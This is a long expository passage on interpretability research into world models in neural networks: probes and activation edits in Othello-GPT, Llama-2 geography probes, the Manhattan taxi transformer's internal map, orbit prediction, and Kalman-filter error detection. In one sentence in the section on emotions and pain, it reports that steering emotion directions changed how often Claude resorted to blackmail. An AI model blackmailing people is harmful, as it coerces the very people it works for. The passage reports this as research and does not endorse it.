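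The edits were stronger evidence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it differently, for example as black instead of white. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal prediction as an error. The edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell even lower, from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorized common move sequences could hardly explain that, since none of them leads to those boards.

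The researchers had to repeat each edit at several successive layers. In one example they show, the altered disc kept returning to its true colour at the next layer until they made further edits. The edits changed only the activations at the latest move, so later layers could still copy the correct information from earlier moves. This explanation is simpler than self-correction, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the network detected a conflict.

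The nonlinear probe proved unnecessary. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, whereas linear probes for black, white and empty reached about 75%.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Then the colour of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is

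c = t × m

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it cannot multiply t by m, even if it can read both perfectly. A nonlinear probe can multiply them, so the worry about the original probe was partly right. That probe was probably doing a small calculation of its own, but the information about the board was in the network.

The linear code also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding one fixed vector to the residual stream at each layer, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. They found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, which suggests how the network computes this code. They also found a direction that marks which discs the latest move flipped.

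### What has been found since

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) provides a check that closely matches the "learned" condition. Garg measured how much of the board a program can predict from simple facts about the moves, such as who played on each square and how long ago, without working out the flips. With squares labeled black, white or empty, the program scored 80%. Garg's linear probe reached only 74% on those labels, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. With squares labeled "mine", "theirs" or "empty", the program scored 81% and the linear probe reached 98.6%, about 92% of the distance from the program's score to a perfect score.

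Other researchers have found board representations in other networks, so they are evidently not an accident of the original one. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a linear representation of the board appears even in transformers with a single layer and a single attention head, and becomes stronger in deeper ones. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They linked the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features.

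It is less clear how Othello-GPT computes the board. Attempts to reverse-engineer it have found many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board, but they don't rule out that it also uses a single compact method. Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often determines the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Few squares are empty by then, and most of those may be legal moves, so a shortcut could be enough to find them.

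Some of these rules weaken the case for a world model more than others. If a rule works out who owns one square and the network then uses the answer to choose moves, the network does represent the board, though it assembles that representation piece by piece. A rule that goes directly from the move list to a legal move bypasses the board. Othello-GPT appears to have both kinds. Nanda and colleagues' edits still changed its moves late in the game, so its board representation affects those moves too but does not fully determine them. A collection of separate rules may also fail in unusual positions, and researchers have found a similar weakness in a network trained on Manhattan taxi routes.

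### Places and dates in language models

Othello-GPT was trained only on game moves, while large language models learn from text on many subjects. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) found evidence that these larger models represent where places are and when people lived. They gave the names of places and historical figures to Meta's Llama-2 models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict the place's latitude and longitude or the year of the person's death. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. On names not used to train them, the probes reached 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model".

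Li, Viégas and Wattenberg were more cautious, because statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how well these statistics predict locations and dates, using static word vectors from the 2010s, such as GloVe, as a control. Each word has one fixed vector that summarises the words it tends to appear near, and no network processes the name. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the same places and people. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

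Barenholtz examined what makes up the large gap that remains. Most of the variation in places' positions is between countries. Guessing the average position of places in each place's true country gives an R² of about 0.96, and guessing the average for a person's true century gives 1.00 after rounding. A probe can therefore get a very high score from activations that contain only the right country or century. Most of Llama-2's advantage came from this kind of information. Within countries, the correlation between its predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35, though this was still higher than GloVe's 0.06.

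Part of the advantage also came from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Averaged word vectors are the same for two towns with the same name. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. The table compares the representations on the places and people that have such a vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death |
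|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words in the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector of the article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 |

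The article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and Llama-2 on year of death when measured by R². The comparison favors the article vectors, because Barenholtz supplied the right article for each name, whereas a language model has to work out who or what the name refers to. Pythia also locates the typical place more accurately, with half the median error of the article vectors, but it presumably makes some very large errors that lower its R².

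Another of Barenholtz's results suggests that Llama-2 contains more detailed geographic information than its ordinary probe scores show. Barenholtz removed from its activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. R² fell almost to zero, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Static word vectors accounted for only part of this. But when Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth, every representation did worse than guessing the average position. If Llama-2 had a single direction for latitude that applied everywhere, a probe trained on four continents should have worked on the fifth. The activations seem to hold many local arrangements of places, but no single coordinate system that a linear probe can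 extend to new regions.

Garg instead checks how well the spelling of a place's name predicts its location. For places around the world, a program given only the short runs of letters in each name can reach an R² of 0.61, well below Llama-2's probes. For places in New York City, however, spelling alone gives 0.33, while the probes reached 0.22 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 for the largest. Garg concludes that the New York scores could come from either a map of the city or clues such as borough names and numbers.

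Barenholtz concludes only that accurate probes on new names are not enough to show that a language model has a model of the world, not that language models lack one. The control also has no bearing on interventions. A static vector can show what information was available from word associations, but it produces no moves or sentences, so it cannot be used to predict what a network will do when someone edits its activations. Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activations to change one disc on its internal board, and its moves changed to match. Comparing probe scores cannot explain away this evidence about the network's computation.

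### Truth, users, emotions and pain

Researchers have used the same kind of probe to argue that language models represent whether a statement is true, who they are talking to, and what someone feels. Some of these claims are much better supported than others. The claims matter for self-monitoring because a system would need information like this to notice a false answer or report on its own condition.

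Probes for truth transfer fairly well between some topics. Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested them on statements about Spanish words and their English translations, where they were 97% accurate. Garg found that a program using only the wording of the statements scored 49%, no better than guessing. But other transfers failed. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements classified just 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly in one Llama-2 model and 55% in a bigger one. At least some of these probes had evidently learned a pattern that reverses when "larger" becomes "smaller".

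The evidence that models represent their users is weaker. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2's activations, with accuracies between 94% and 98%. Garg got 92% to 98% using only the words of the conversation. Language models had written these conversations to display those attributes, so the scores don't show whether Llama-2 represented the user.

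For emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories in which a character feels a certain emotion, without naming it or using a direct synonym. They found directions in Claude's activations that identified the emotion. But leaving out the word *grief* does not remove the other words that usually accompany it. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 similar ones about 12 emotions, which a different model had written from the same prompt. Averaged static vectors identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of new stories, compared with about 8% for guessing. The static vector for the emotion's name alone, without any example stories, identified it in 28% to 33%.

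Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) reported a "pain axis" in 25 language models. They used first-person sentences that end with "I feel:" and describe pain, fear, unpleasant events or ordinary sensations. Barenholtz tested how well averages of static word vectors separate the pain sentences from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages scored 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. They also reproduced most of the pattern of overlap between pain, fear and negative emotion. But they were much worse than the models at distinguishing pain from intense positive experiences, scoring 0.66 to 0.71, so the models contain something that averages of word vectors lack.

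Both sets of researchers also changed the models' behaviour by adding these directions to the activations. Sofroniew and colleagues, for instance, reported effects on how often Claude resorted to blackmail. As with Othello, Barenholtz's control does not bear on these results. But the results do not show whom the representation is about. When Claude processes a story about a grieving character, a direction for grief may describe the character. Similarly, a sentence that begins "The knife slices into my finger" has a fictional narrator, whom the representation may describe. Adding such a direction might change behaviour only because the model continues the text as a grieving or injured speaker would. To count as part of a self-model, the representation would have to vary with the model's own state while the described person's feelings stayed the same, and neither the probes nor the edits test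 whether it does.

### Correspondence and use

Many philosophers, like Craik, start their account of what makes something a representation of the world with structural correspondence, a likeness of structure between a model and what it represents. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether such correspondence could give language models representations of the world beyond text. Williams explains that correspondence cannot be sufficient by itself, because almost any structure corresponds to something. If it were sufficient, things would qualify as representations as easily as they qualify as models under Conant and Ashby's theorem.

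Nicholas Shea and others therefore also require that the system be able to exploit the correspondence. Williams illustrates this with place cells, neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular location. Cells for nearby places tend to be active together. In several models of how mammals plan routes, the brain runs this network "offline" and uses the links between cells, not just what each cell indicates, to find the shortest way to a goal. In a version of the paper published in *Mind & Language*, Williams calls it a "live empirical possibility" that language models trained only on text meet the requirements for this kind of representation.

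The second condition is partly the causal test that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose, but an intervention can also succeed with representations that have no relevant structure. A smoke alarm's signal, for example, corresponds to smoke and sets off the siren, but it isn't a map of anything. Artiga (2026) describes a view called structuralism, which holds that representations that exploit a correspondence are a different kind from detectors like the alarm. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, suggests that some representations in language models are "purely nominal", with no meaningful structural relation among them.

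Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's representation of individual squares, and its moves changed as they should. That is good evidence that the network represents who owns each square and uses the information. It doesn't show that the vectors for neighbouring squares are related in a way that mirrors the board, or that the network uses such a relation. The knowledge that C4 is next to C5 could instead be in the weights, as part of many separate rules about lines of squares. Li, Hopkins and colleagues plotted the directions their probes learned and found a rough grid. But they also found a more jumbled grid in a network with random weights, and they didn't test whether Othello-GPT uses this geometry.

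So the philosophers' conditions add something to a claim that a network has a map or a timeline, but little to a claim that it represents a particular fact. To test for a map, researchers would have to alter a relation. For example, they could change the activations for Lyon to place it further north, then check whether the model's answers about distances and directions to other cities all changed to match.

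Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They assigned a fruit to each point of a small grid and gave language models a list of the fruits visited on a random walk across it. A few pairs of fruits then showed a move of two steps to the right, and the models had to make the same move from a new starting point. A linear probe mapped the activations for each fruit to a point on a plane so that neighbours on the grid were close together. The probe recovered the grid equally well whether or not the prompt included worked examples from other grids, but the models did better at the task with the examples.

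To find out why, Matsutani and colleagues erased the plane from the activations and compared the damage with the effect of erasing random directions. The difference was larger when the prompt contained worked examples. The structural correspondence was present with and without the examples, but the models relied on it more with them, so the philosophers' two conditions can vary separately in a language model. The random directions are a limited comparison, though, because erasing other information that the task requires might have done as much damage.

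## Can a network with an accurate internal map still go wrong?

A neural network can have an accurate internal map but be wrong about where it is on that map, like a robot vacuum that someone has picked up and moved. This happens in a transformer that learned to give taxi directions in Manhattan. A 2024 study of its outputs concluded that its internal street map was incoherent, but a 2026 study of its activations found that the map was accurate and that the network sometimes lost track of its position.

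### A street map that looked incoherent

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences that each gave a taxi ride's origin and destination, then its moves as compass directions ("N NW NE E"), then an end marker. The sequences never named the intersections along the way, so a network could keep track of the taxi only by working out where each move led.

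They trained separate networks on three kinds of route. The first were the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points. The second were "noisy" shortest routes, found after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic. The third were random walks through the city that ended at the listed destination.

All three networks scored well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was almost always a legal move, meaning that a street led in that direction. A probe identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route on 97% of new trips.

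However, legal moves are weak evidence of an accurate internal map. In a hypothetical version of Connect 4, two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions may also allow the same next moves and differ only in which moves will be legal much later. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whole sequences of moves.

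The compression test compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. One taxi might have gone north and then east, and the other east and then north. The same continuations are now legal for both. The test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after either route. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

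The distinction test uses pairs of routes that lead to different intersections or have different destinations. Some continuations are legal after the first route but not after the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after only the first route. Precision is the share of the network's predicted differences between the two routes that are real. A network with a perfect map would score 1 on every measure.

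| Training routes | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the networks' directions implied. They kept the real intersections and had a program add the streets needed to make the generated routes possible, using real streets wherever it could. Even for the network trained on random walks, the resulting map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether a few random errors could have caused this, they took correct routes and randomly changed moves at the network's own error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one.

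Finally, Vafa and colleagues forced the taxis to take detours by sometimes replacing the network's move with the legal move it had ranked lowest. For the network trained on shortest routes, detours on 1% of moves cut the share of valid rides from 99% to 66%, and detours on 10% cut it to 6%. The network trained on random walks was much more robust, but only 51% of its rides were valid when detours replaced three-quarters of its moves. They concluded that all the networks were very far from recovering Manhattan's street map.

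### The map inside the network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the network trained on random walks. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides passing through it and subtracted the average over all intersections to get a direction in activation space. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was nearest to the current activations. For 99.6% of intersections, this reading was right at least 90% of the time.

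They then tested whether the network used this information, with an edit they call teleportation. Suppose that the taxi is at intersection X, just west of its destination, so the right move is east. Another intersection, T, is just south of the destination, and the right move from there is north. If h is the activation vector, and u_X and u_T are the directions for the two intersections, the edit is

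h′ = h − 1.5 u_X + 1.5 u_T

In 200 test cases, the network's next move was correct for T 93% of the time after the edit, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the researchers used the directions of random intersections. In a larger test, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they could test.

The network also represents how intersections connect. Beckmann and colleagues trained eight probes, one for each compass direction, to predict from the activations which intersection the taxi would reach by moving that way. At intersections held out of training, the probes picked the correct next intersection from 4,516 candidates 89.2% of the time. The researchers also inserted the activation direction for one intersection and supplied a move. For 76.6% of streets, the activation direction that then grew most belonged to the correct next intersection. This goes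 further than the edits to single squares in Othello-GPT, because it shows that the network computes the relation between two places. The activations also contain each intersection's latitude and longitude, but Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the network uses them.

To reach a destination, the network needs to choose among the legal moves. It does this with what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, two dimensions of the activations that encode the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a different direction, the taxi went that way, with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of long trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

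### How an accurate map produces illegal moves

The network stores the directions for the 4,516 intersections in superposition, using fewer dimensions than there are intersections, so the directions overlap. The activation vector has 1,600 dimensions, and 244 of these account for 90% of the variation among the intersections' directions. Because of the overlap, when the direction for one intersection is active, many others are partly active too.

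A little algebra shows when this becomes a problem. Let u_T be the direction for the taxi's true intersection, scaled to length 1, and let w be the strength of the signal along it. The rest of the activation vector, e, is interference. Then

v = w u_T + e

The reading for the true intersection is w. For a wrong intersection L, whose direction is at an angle θ to the true one, the reading is w cos θ + e · u_L. The wrong intersection comes out on top if

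e · u_L > w(1 − cos θ)

The researchers repaired weak position signals by restoring them to a strength of 509. At that strength, it would take interference of about 468 for an intersection almost unrelated to the true one (a cosine of 0.08) to score higher than the true one. In the network's worst failures, the median strength was 171, so interference of about 157 would be enough.

Most such errors do no immediate harm, because intersections that allow the same moves tend to be represented by similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. If the network confuses two intersections where a taxi can go only north or east, its next move will still be legal. Errors become harmful when the network mistakes an intersection for a less similar one, or when several wrong intersections together make an illegal move more likely.

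The researchers looked for these failures in rides like those that Vafa and colleagues had used to draw their map. The network made an illegal move on 8.5% of the rides, and the failures fell mainly into four kinds:

| Failure | What happens | Share of illegal moves | Reduction in illegal-move probability after removing interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | A wrong but somewhat similar intersection is the most active | 25% | 80% |
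| Silent slip | The true intersection is the most active, but wrong ones still promote an illegal move | 24% | 90% |
| Full corruption | The position signal is very weak and an almost unrelated intersection is the most active | 29% | 63% |
| Give-up slip | A signal to end the ride is active, along with strong interference | 16% | 74% |

In most of the remaining 6%, the network had given illegal moves a total probability below 0.1%, but random sampling picked one anyway.

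These rides were much harder than the ones in training, with the origin and destination typically 32 moves apart instead of nine. Only 0.1% of training positions came at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go, but 57% of the failures happened at such positions. The position signal becomes much weaker there, and interference grows as a ride gets longer.

### What the behavioural tests had measured

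When Vafa and colleagues checked their reconstructed map, they compared a wrong map with random errors but left out a third possibility, an accurate map with the wrong position on it. Errors of this third kind follow a pattern. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the direction for a wrong intersection, the network often chose moves that were illegal at the taxi's actual position, and all of those moves were legal at the wrong intersection. A program that tries to fit these moves to the taxi's actual position will draw streets that don't exist.

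A low score on the compression test can also mean that the network loses track of its position on a long ride, even if it had recognised that the two routes ended at the same intersection. In a sample of 146 pairs of routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed. The failures arose later, in the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same but moved the destination from a few moves away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Similarly, a single forced detour weakened the position signal no more than an ordinary move did, but repeated detours led to long, unlikely rides on which the signal was weak.

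In a final test, the researchers added the direction for the correct intersection after every move. Legal rides rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Better information about position helped, which would be surprising if the map itself were incoherent. But more than a quarter of detour rides still failed, so adding the position at one layer does not fully fix the problem. The correct positions also came from outside the network, from a program that followed the taxi on the real map.

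The two studies use partly different definitions of recovering a world model. Vafa and colleagues define it by behaviour, requiring a network to accept every legal sequence of moves and no illegal ones. The network trained on random walks still fails by that definition, but the later study refutes their explanation that it fails because its internal map is incoherent.

The original verdict still holds for the other two networks. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on noisy shortest routes. Both networks had a working goal compass, but they succeeded on almost none of the detour rides. However, in a separate experiment on the shortest-routes network, a trained probe identified the current intersection correctly 92.3% of the time, much as Vafa and colleagues' probe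 had. Yet teleportation along that probe's directions worked only 20.5% of the time. The network therefore contains much of the information, but not in a form that it clearly uses.

The training routes seem to have made the biggest difference. A network that sees only efficient routes gets no practice at continuing after a wrong turn. The training method matters too. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on shortest routes handles detours better and scores higher on compression if it learns to predict several moves ahead, not just one. A better route-finder does not always have a better map. Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrower network, trained for longer on random walks, had a similarly accurate map but lost its place about a third as often.

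### Recovering from a slip without noticing it

During the long rides of the network trained on random walks, its most active intersection was the wrong one on 1.52% of steps. In about two-thirds of these cases, the correct intersection was the most active again within five moves.

The network recovers because at each step it combines the latest move with the positions it computed at earlier steps. Beckmann and colleagues showed this by erasing parts of the record of past positions on rides of 27 to 34 moves. With the whole record, they could read the current intersection correctly 99.8% of the time. Accuracy was 14.8% with no past positions, 60.0% with only the most recent one, 91.7% with six, and 99.2% with twenty. Erasing the record of past moves instead had almost no effect, so the network does not retrace the whole ride from its origin.

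They then studied 400 slips from which the network had recovered on the next move. When they restricted it to the last three positions, the reading was right in 43.5% of these cases, compared with 74% at equivalent points in rides without a slip. The older positions, from before the slip, must therefore contribute to the repair.

The network corrects its position estimate without representing that it made an error. It does the same calculation at every step, whether or not it has just slipped, and enough correct positions in the record can outweigh a wrong one. A thermometer that displays the average of its last twenty readings recovers from a bad reading in much the same way, though nothing in it registers that the reading was bad. Beckmann and colleagues report no signal in the network that marks a slip, and the recovery doesn't need one. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the network shows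 no sign of monitoring its position estimate, so it has no basis for controlling what it does next, such as becoming more cautious after a slip or stopping to work out where it is.

The signal behind give-up slips comes closest to being an exception. It becomes active late in a ride when the destination is still far away, and it makes the network more likely to end the ride. But when the researchers suppressed it, illegal moves remained almost as likely as before. The signal probably reflects how long the ride has lasted and how far is left to go, not whether the network has the right position.

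### Structure that a language model has but doesn't use

In the taxi network, the position signal was sometimes too weak. A language model can also build a clear representation of a structure and then fail to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a representation "inert" for the task.

They showed four open-weight language models a long sequence of neighbouring words from a grid or a line, a method Matsutani and colleagues later adapted for their fruit grids. As the sequence went on, the models' activations for neighbouring words became more alike, until they mirrored the layout. The models could usually continue the sequence with a valid word if they had to do so immediately. They struggled when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, with only a few formatting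 tokens in between. Their activations mirrored the layout just as well in both cases.

In a harder task, the models saw examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and had to apply it to a new word. They were right about 40% of the time on a 4 × 4 grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The models' activations mirrored the grid less well when words appeared in the examples of the rule than when the same words appeared in the original sequence, which suggests that the structure only partly carried over to the part of the prompt where the models needed it.

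GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 still had the problem when they wrote out their reasoning. They did better than the open-weight models when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini 2.5 made almost no errors when the prompt stated the layout.

Newer models do much better if they first see the task solved on other grids. Matsutani and colleagues found improvements in nine models from seven families, and their erasure experiment showed that such demonstrations make models rely more on the grid. GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 demonstrations, even with its written reasoning turned off. Lepori and colleagues had tried up to three demonstrations without success, but theirs reused the same assignment of words to positions.

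Some of the improvement comes from ruling out words, which doesn't require using the grid. The examples of the rule and the question together use 13 of the 16 words on a 4 × 4 grid, and the answer is always one of the three left over. With more demonstrations, models chose one of those three more often. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the sequence for the final question, which destroys the information about its layout, the Qwen3 models did nearly as well as before. The strongest models did clearly worse, so they had been using the layout. When these models chose one of the three remaining words, their accuracy was well above the one in three expected from guessing, and it rose with more demonstrations.

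The demonstrations also changed where the grid was in the activations. The words' positions relative to each other barely changed, but a probe trained on activations from prompts with demonstrations could not read the grid from prompts without them. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations move the grid into directions that later steps of the computation can read more easily. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by moving the grid themselves.

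### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict very well from a representation that is no help with a closely related question. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of where the planets would go next had an R² above 0.9999. The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r is

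F = G m₁m₂ / r²

To find out whether the network had learned anything like this law, they trained it further on examples of the correct forces and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. They then used a program that searches for formulas to describe the strength of the predicted forces in five samples of solar systems. The program found a different formula for each sample, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

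Because this method tests what a network can readily learn next rather than what its activations contain, a poor result could mean that the network has no representation of force or that it has one that further training doesn't use. The same study found that Othello networks, when trained further to reconstruct the board, often produced an incorrect board that had the same legal moves as the real one. Vafa and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks group positions by their legal moves instead of tracking the board. The taxi network also groups intersections by their legal moves, yet it has a distinct direction for almost every intersection, so such grouping doesn't prove that a network lacks the finer detail.

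For the orbits, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the network did not even represent position accurately. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token, so at the start of training the vectors for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, a linear formula could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network cannot compute the accurate distances it needs to calculate the force.

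Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on simpler orbits, representing the coordinates directly as numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. What the networks learned depended on how much of the past they could use. With 100 past positions, a network learned something like Kepler's description of orbits. Probes could read the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With just two positions, a network learned something like Newton's explanation of orbits, and probes reached about 0.999 for the force but only 0.9 for the ellipse.

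The network with the longer record also made more accurate predictions, so better prediction did not bring it closer to Newton's law. An ellipse correctly describes an orbit and is enough to predict the planet's next position. However, Liu and colleagues used only probes, not interventions, and they did not repeat the test in which a network learns to predict forces from examples.

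## How can a model of the world or of oneself expose an error?

The taxi network recovered from most of its slips, but nothing in it detected them. For decades, engineers have been building machines that do detect such things. These machines use a model to predict what their sensors will read, then compare the prediction with the actual reading. The difference between the two is the prediction error, and a large one means that something is wrong. The world may have changed, a sensor may have failed, the machine's body may be damaged, or the model may have been wrong from the start.

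Exposing an error requires comparing the model's prediction with an observation that doesn't come from the model. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, which learned to exploit the flaws in its simulated Doom game, had no such observation during training. A machine that has one can detect an error with a few lines of arithmetic, but determining the cause is much harder.

### A test for surprising readings

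The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is the standard way to combine a prediction with a measurement. Suppose that a delivery robot is driving down a long corridor. From its last position and the turning of its wheels, it predicts that it is now 10.0 metres from the start. The prediction has a variance (the average squared error) of P = 0.5. A sensor then measures the position, and its readings have a variance of R = 0.5. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up, so the gap between the reading and the prediction should have a variance of

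S = P + R = 1.0

The filter squares the gap between the reading z and the prediction x̂, then divides by this variance:

d² = (z − x̂)² / S

If the model is right and the errors follow a bell curve, d² stays below 3.84 for 95% of readings. A reading of 10.8 gives d² = 0.8² / 1.0 = 0.64, so the filter accepts it. The filter then moves the estimate a fraction K = P / S of the way to the reading. Here K is 0.5 because the prediction and the sensor are equally reliable. The new estimate is 10.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 10.4 metres, and its variance falls to 0.25.

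A reading of 13 gives 3² / 1.0 = 9. A healthy system would produce a gap that large less than 0.3% of the time, so the filter flags the reading. Many filters would also discard it, because accepting it would move the estimate to 11.5 metres, which matches neither the wheel data nor the sensor reading.

The result depends on how uncertain the robot's prediction was before the reading. If the robot had just crossed a wet floor and its prediction had a variance of 4.5, the same reading would give 9 / 5 = 1.8. The filter would accept the reading and move the estimate to 12.7 metres. To detect errors reliably, the robot needs a realistic estimate of its uncertainty as well as a good estimate of its position.

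The test cannot tell which part of the system is wrong. Let x be the robot's true position and v the sensor's error. Then

z − x̂ = (x − x̂) + v

The gap between the sensor reading and the prediction is 3 metres if the wheels have slipped and the prediction is 3 metres short, or if the prediction is perfect and the sensor reads 3 metres too high. The filter receives only the sum of the two errors, so it cannot distinguish these cases. The prediction and the sensor may also both be working normally, and the gap may look too large only because the engineer set the variances too low.

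Discarding the reading is right if the sensor has glitched. But if someone has picked the robot up and put it down at 13 metres, discarding the reading means ignoring the only correct source. The filter will then keep rejecting good readings until its own uncertainty has grown enough for it to accept them.

The test misses some errors. Suppose a knock leaves the sensor reading 1 metre too high from then on. The first bad reading gives a d² of about 1, which passes the test, so the filter moves its estimate towards that reading. After a number of such readings, the prediction agrees with the sensor even though both are 1 metre too high. The test also raises false alarms. At a 95% threshold, one healthy reading in twenty fails, so a robot that takes ten readings a second would flag a healthy one about every two seconds. Engineers therefore often set a higher threshold or wait for several failures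 in a row.

### Working out which part is at fault

To find the cause of a mismatch between its model and what it observes, a system needs a model whose parts it can suspect separately. It also needs a starting assumption about what is correct. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, point out that a technician troubleshooting a circuit presumes that the design is right, so any mismatch indicates a broken part, whereas a scientist testing a theory presumes that nature is right, so a mismatch indicates a mistake in the theory.

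Their worked example is a circuit with three multipliers and two adders:

```
multiplier 1:  3 × 2 = X
multiplier 2:  2 × 3 = Y
multiplier 3:  2 × 3 = Z

adder 1:  X + Y = F    predicted 12, measured 10
adder 2:  Y + Z = G    predicted 12, measured 12
```

The prediction that F is 12 relies on multiplier 1, multiplier 2 and adder 1, so at least one of those three is broken. De Kleer and Williams call such a set a conflict. The correct reading at G produces another, less obvious conflict. If multiplier 1 and adder 1 both work, X is 6, and Y must be 4 to make F equal 10. If multiplier 3 and adder 2 work too, G should then be 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so at least one of those four parts is broken.

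An explanation has to include at least one part from every conflict. Four explanations do so without naming more parts than they need:

- Adder 1 is broken.
- Multiplier 1 is broken.
- Multiplier 2 and adder 2 are both broken.
- Multiplier 2 and multiplier 3 are both broken.

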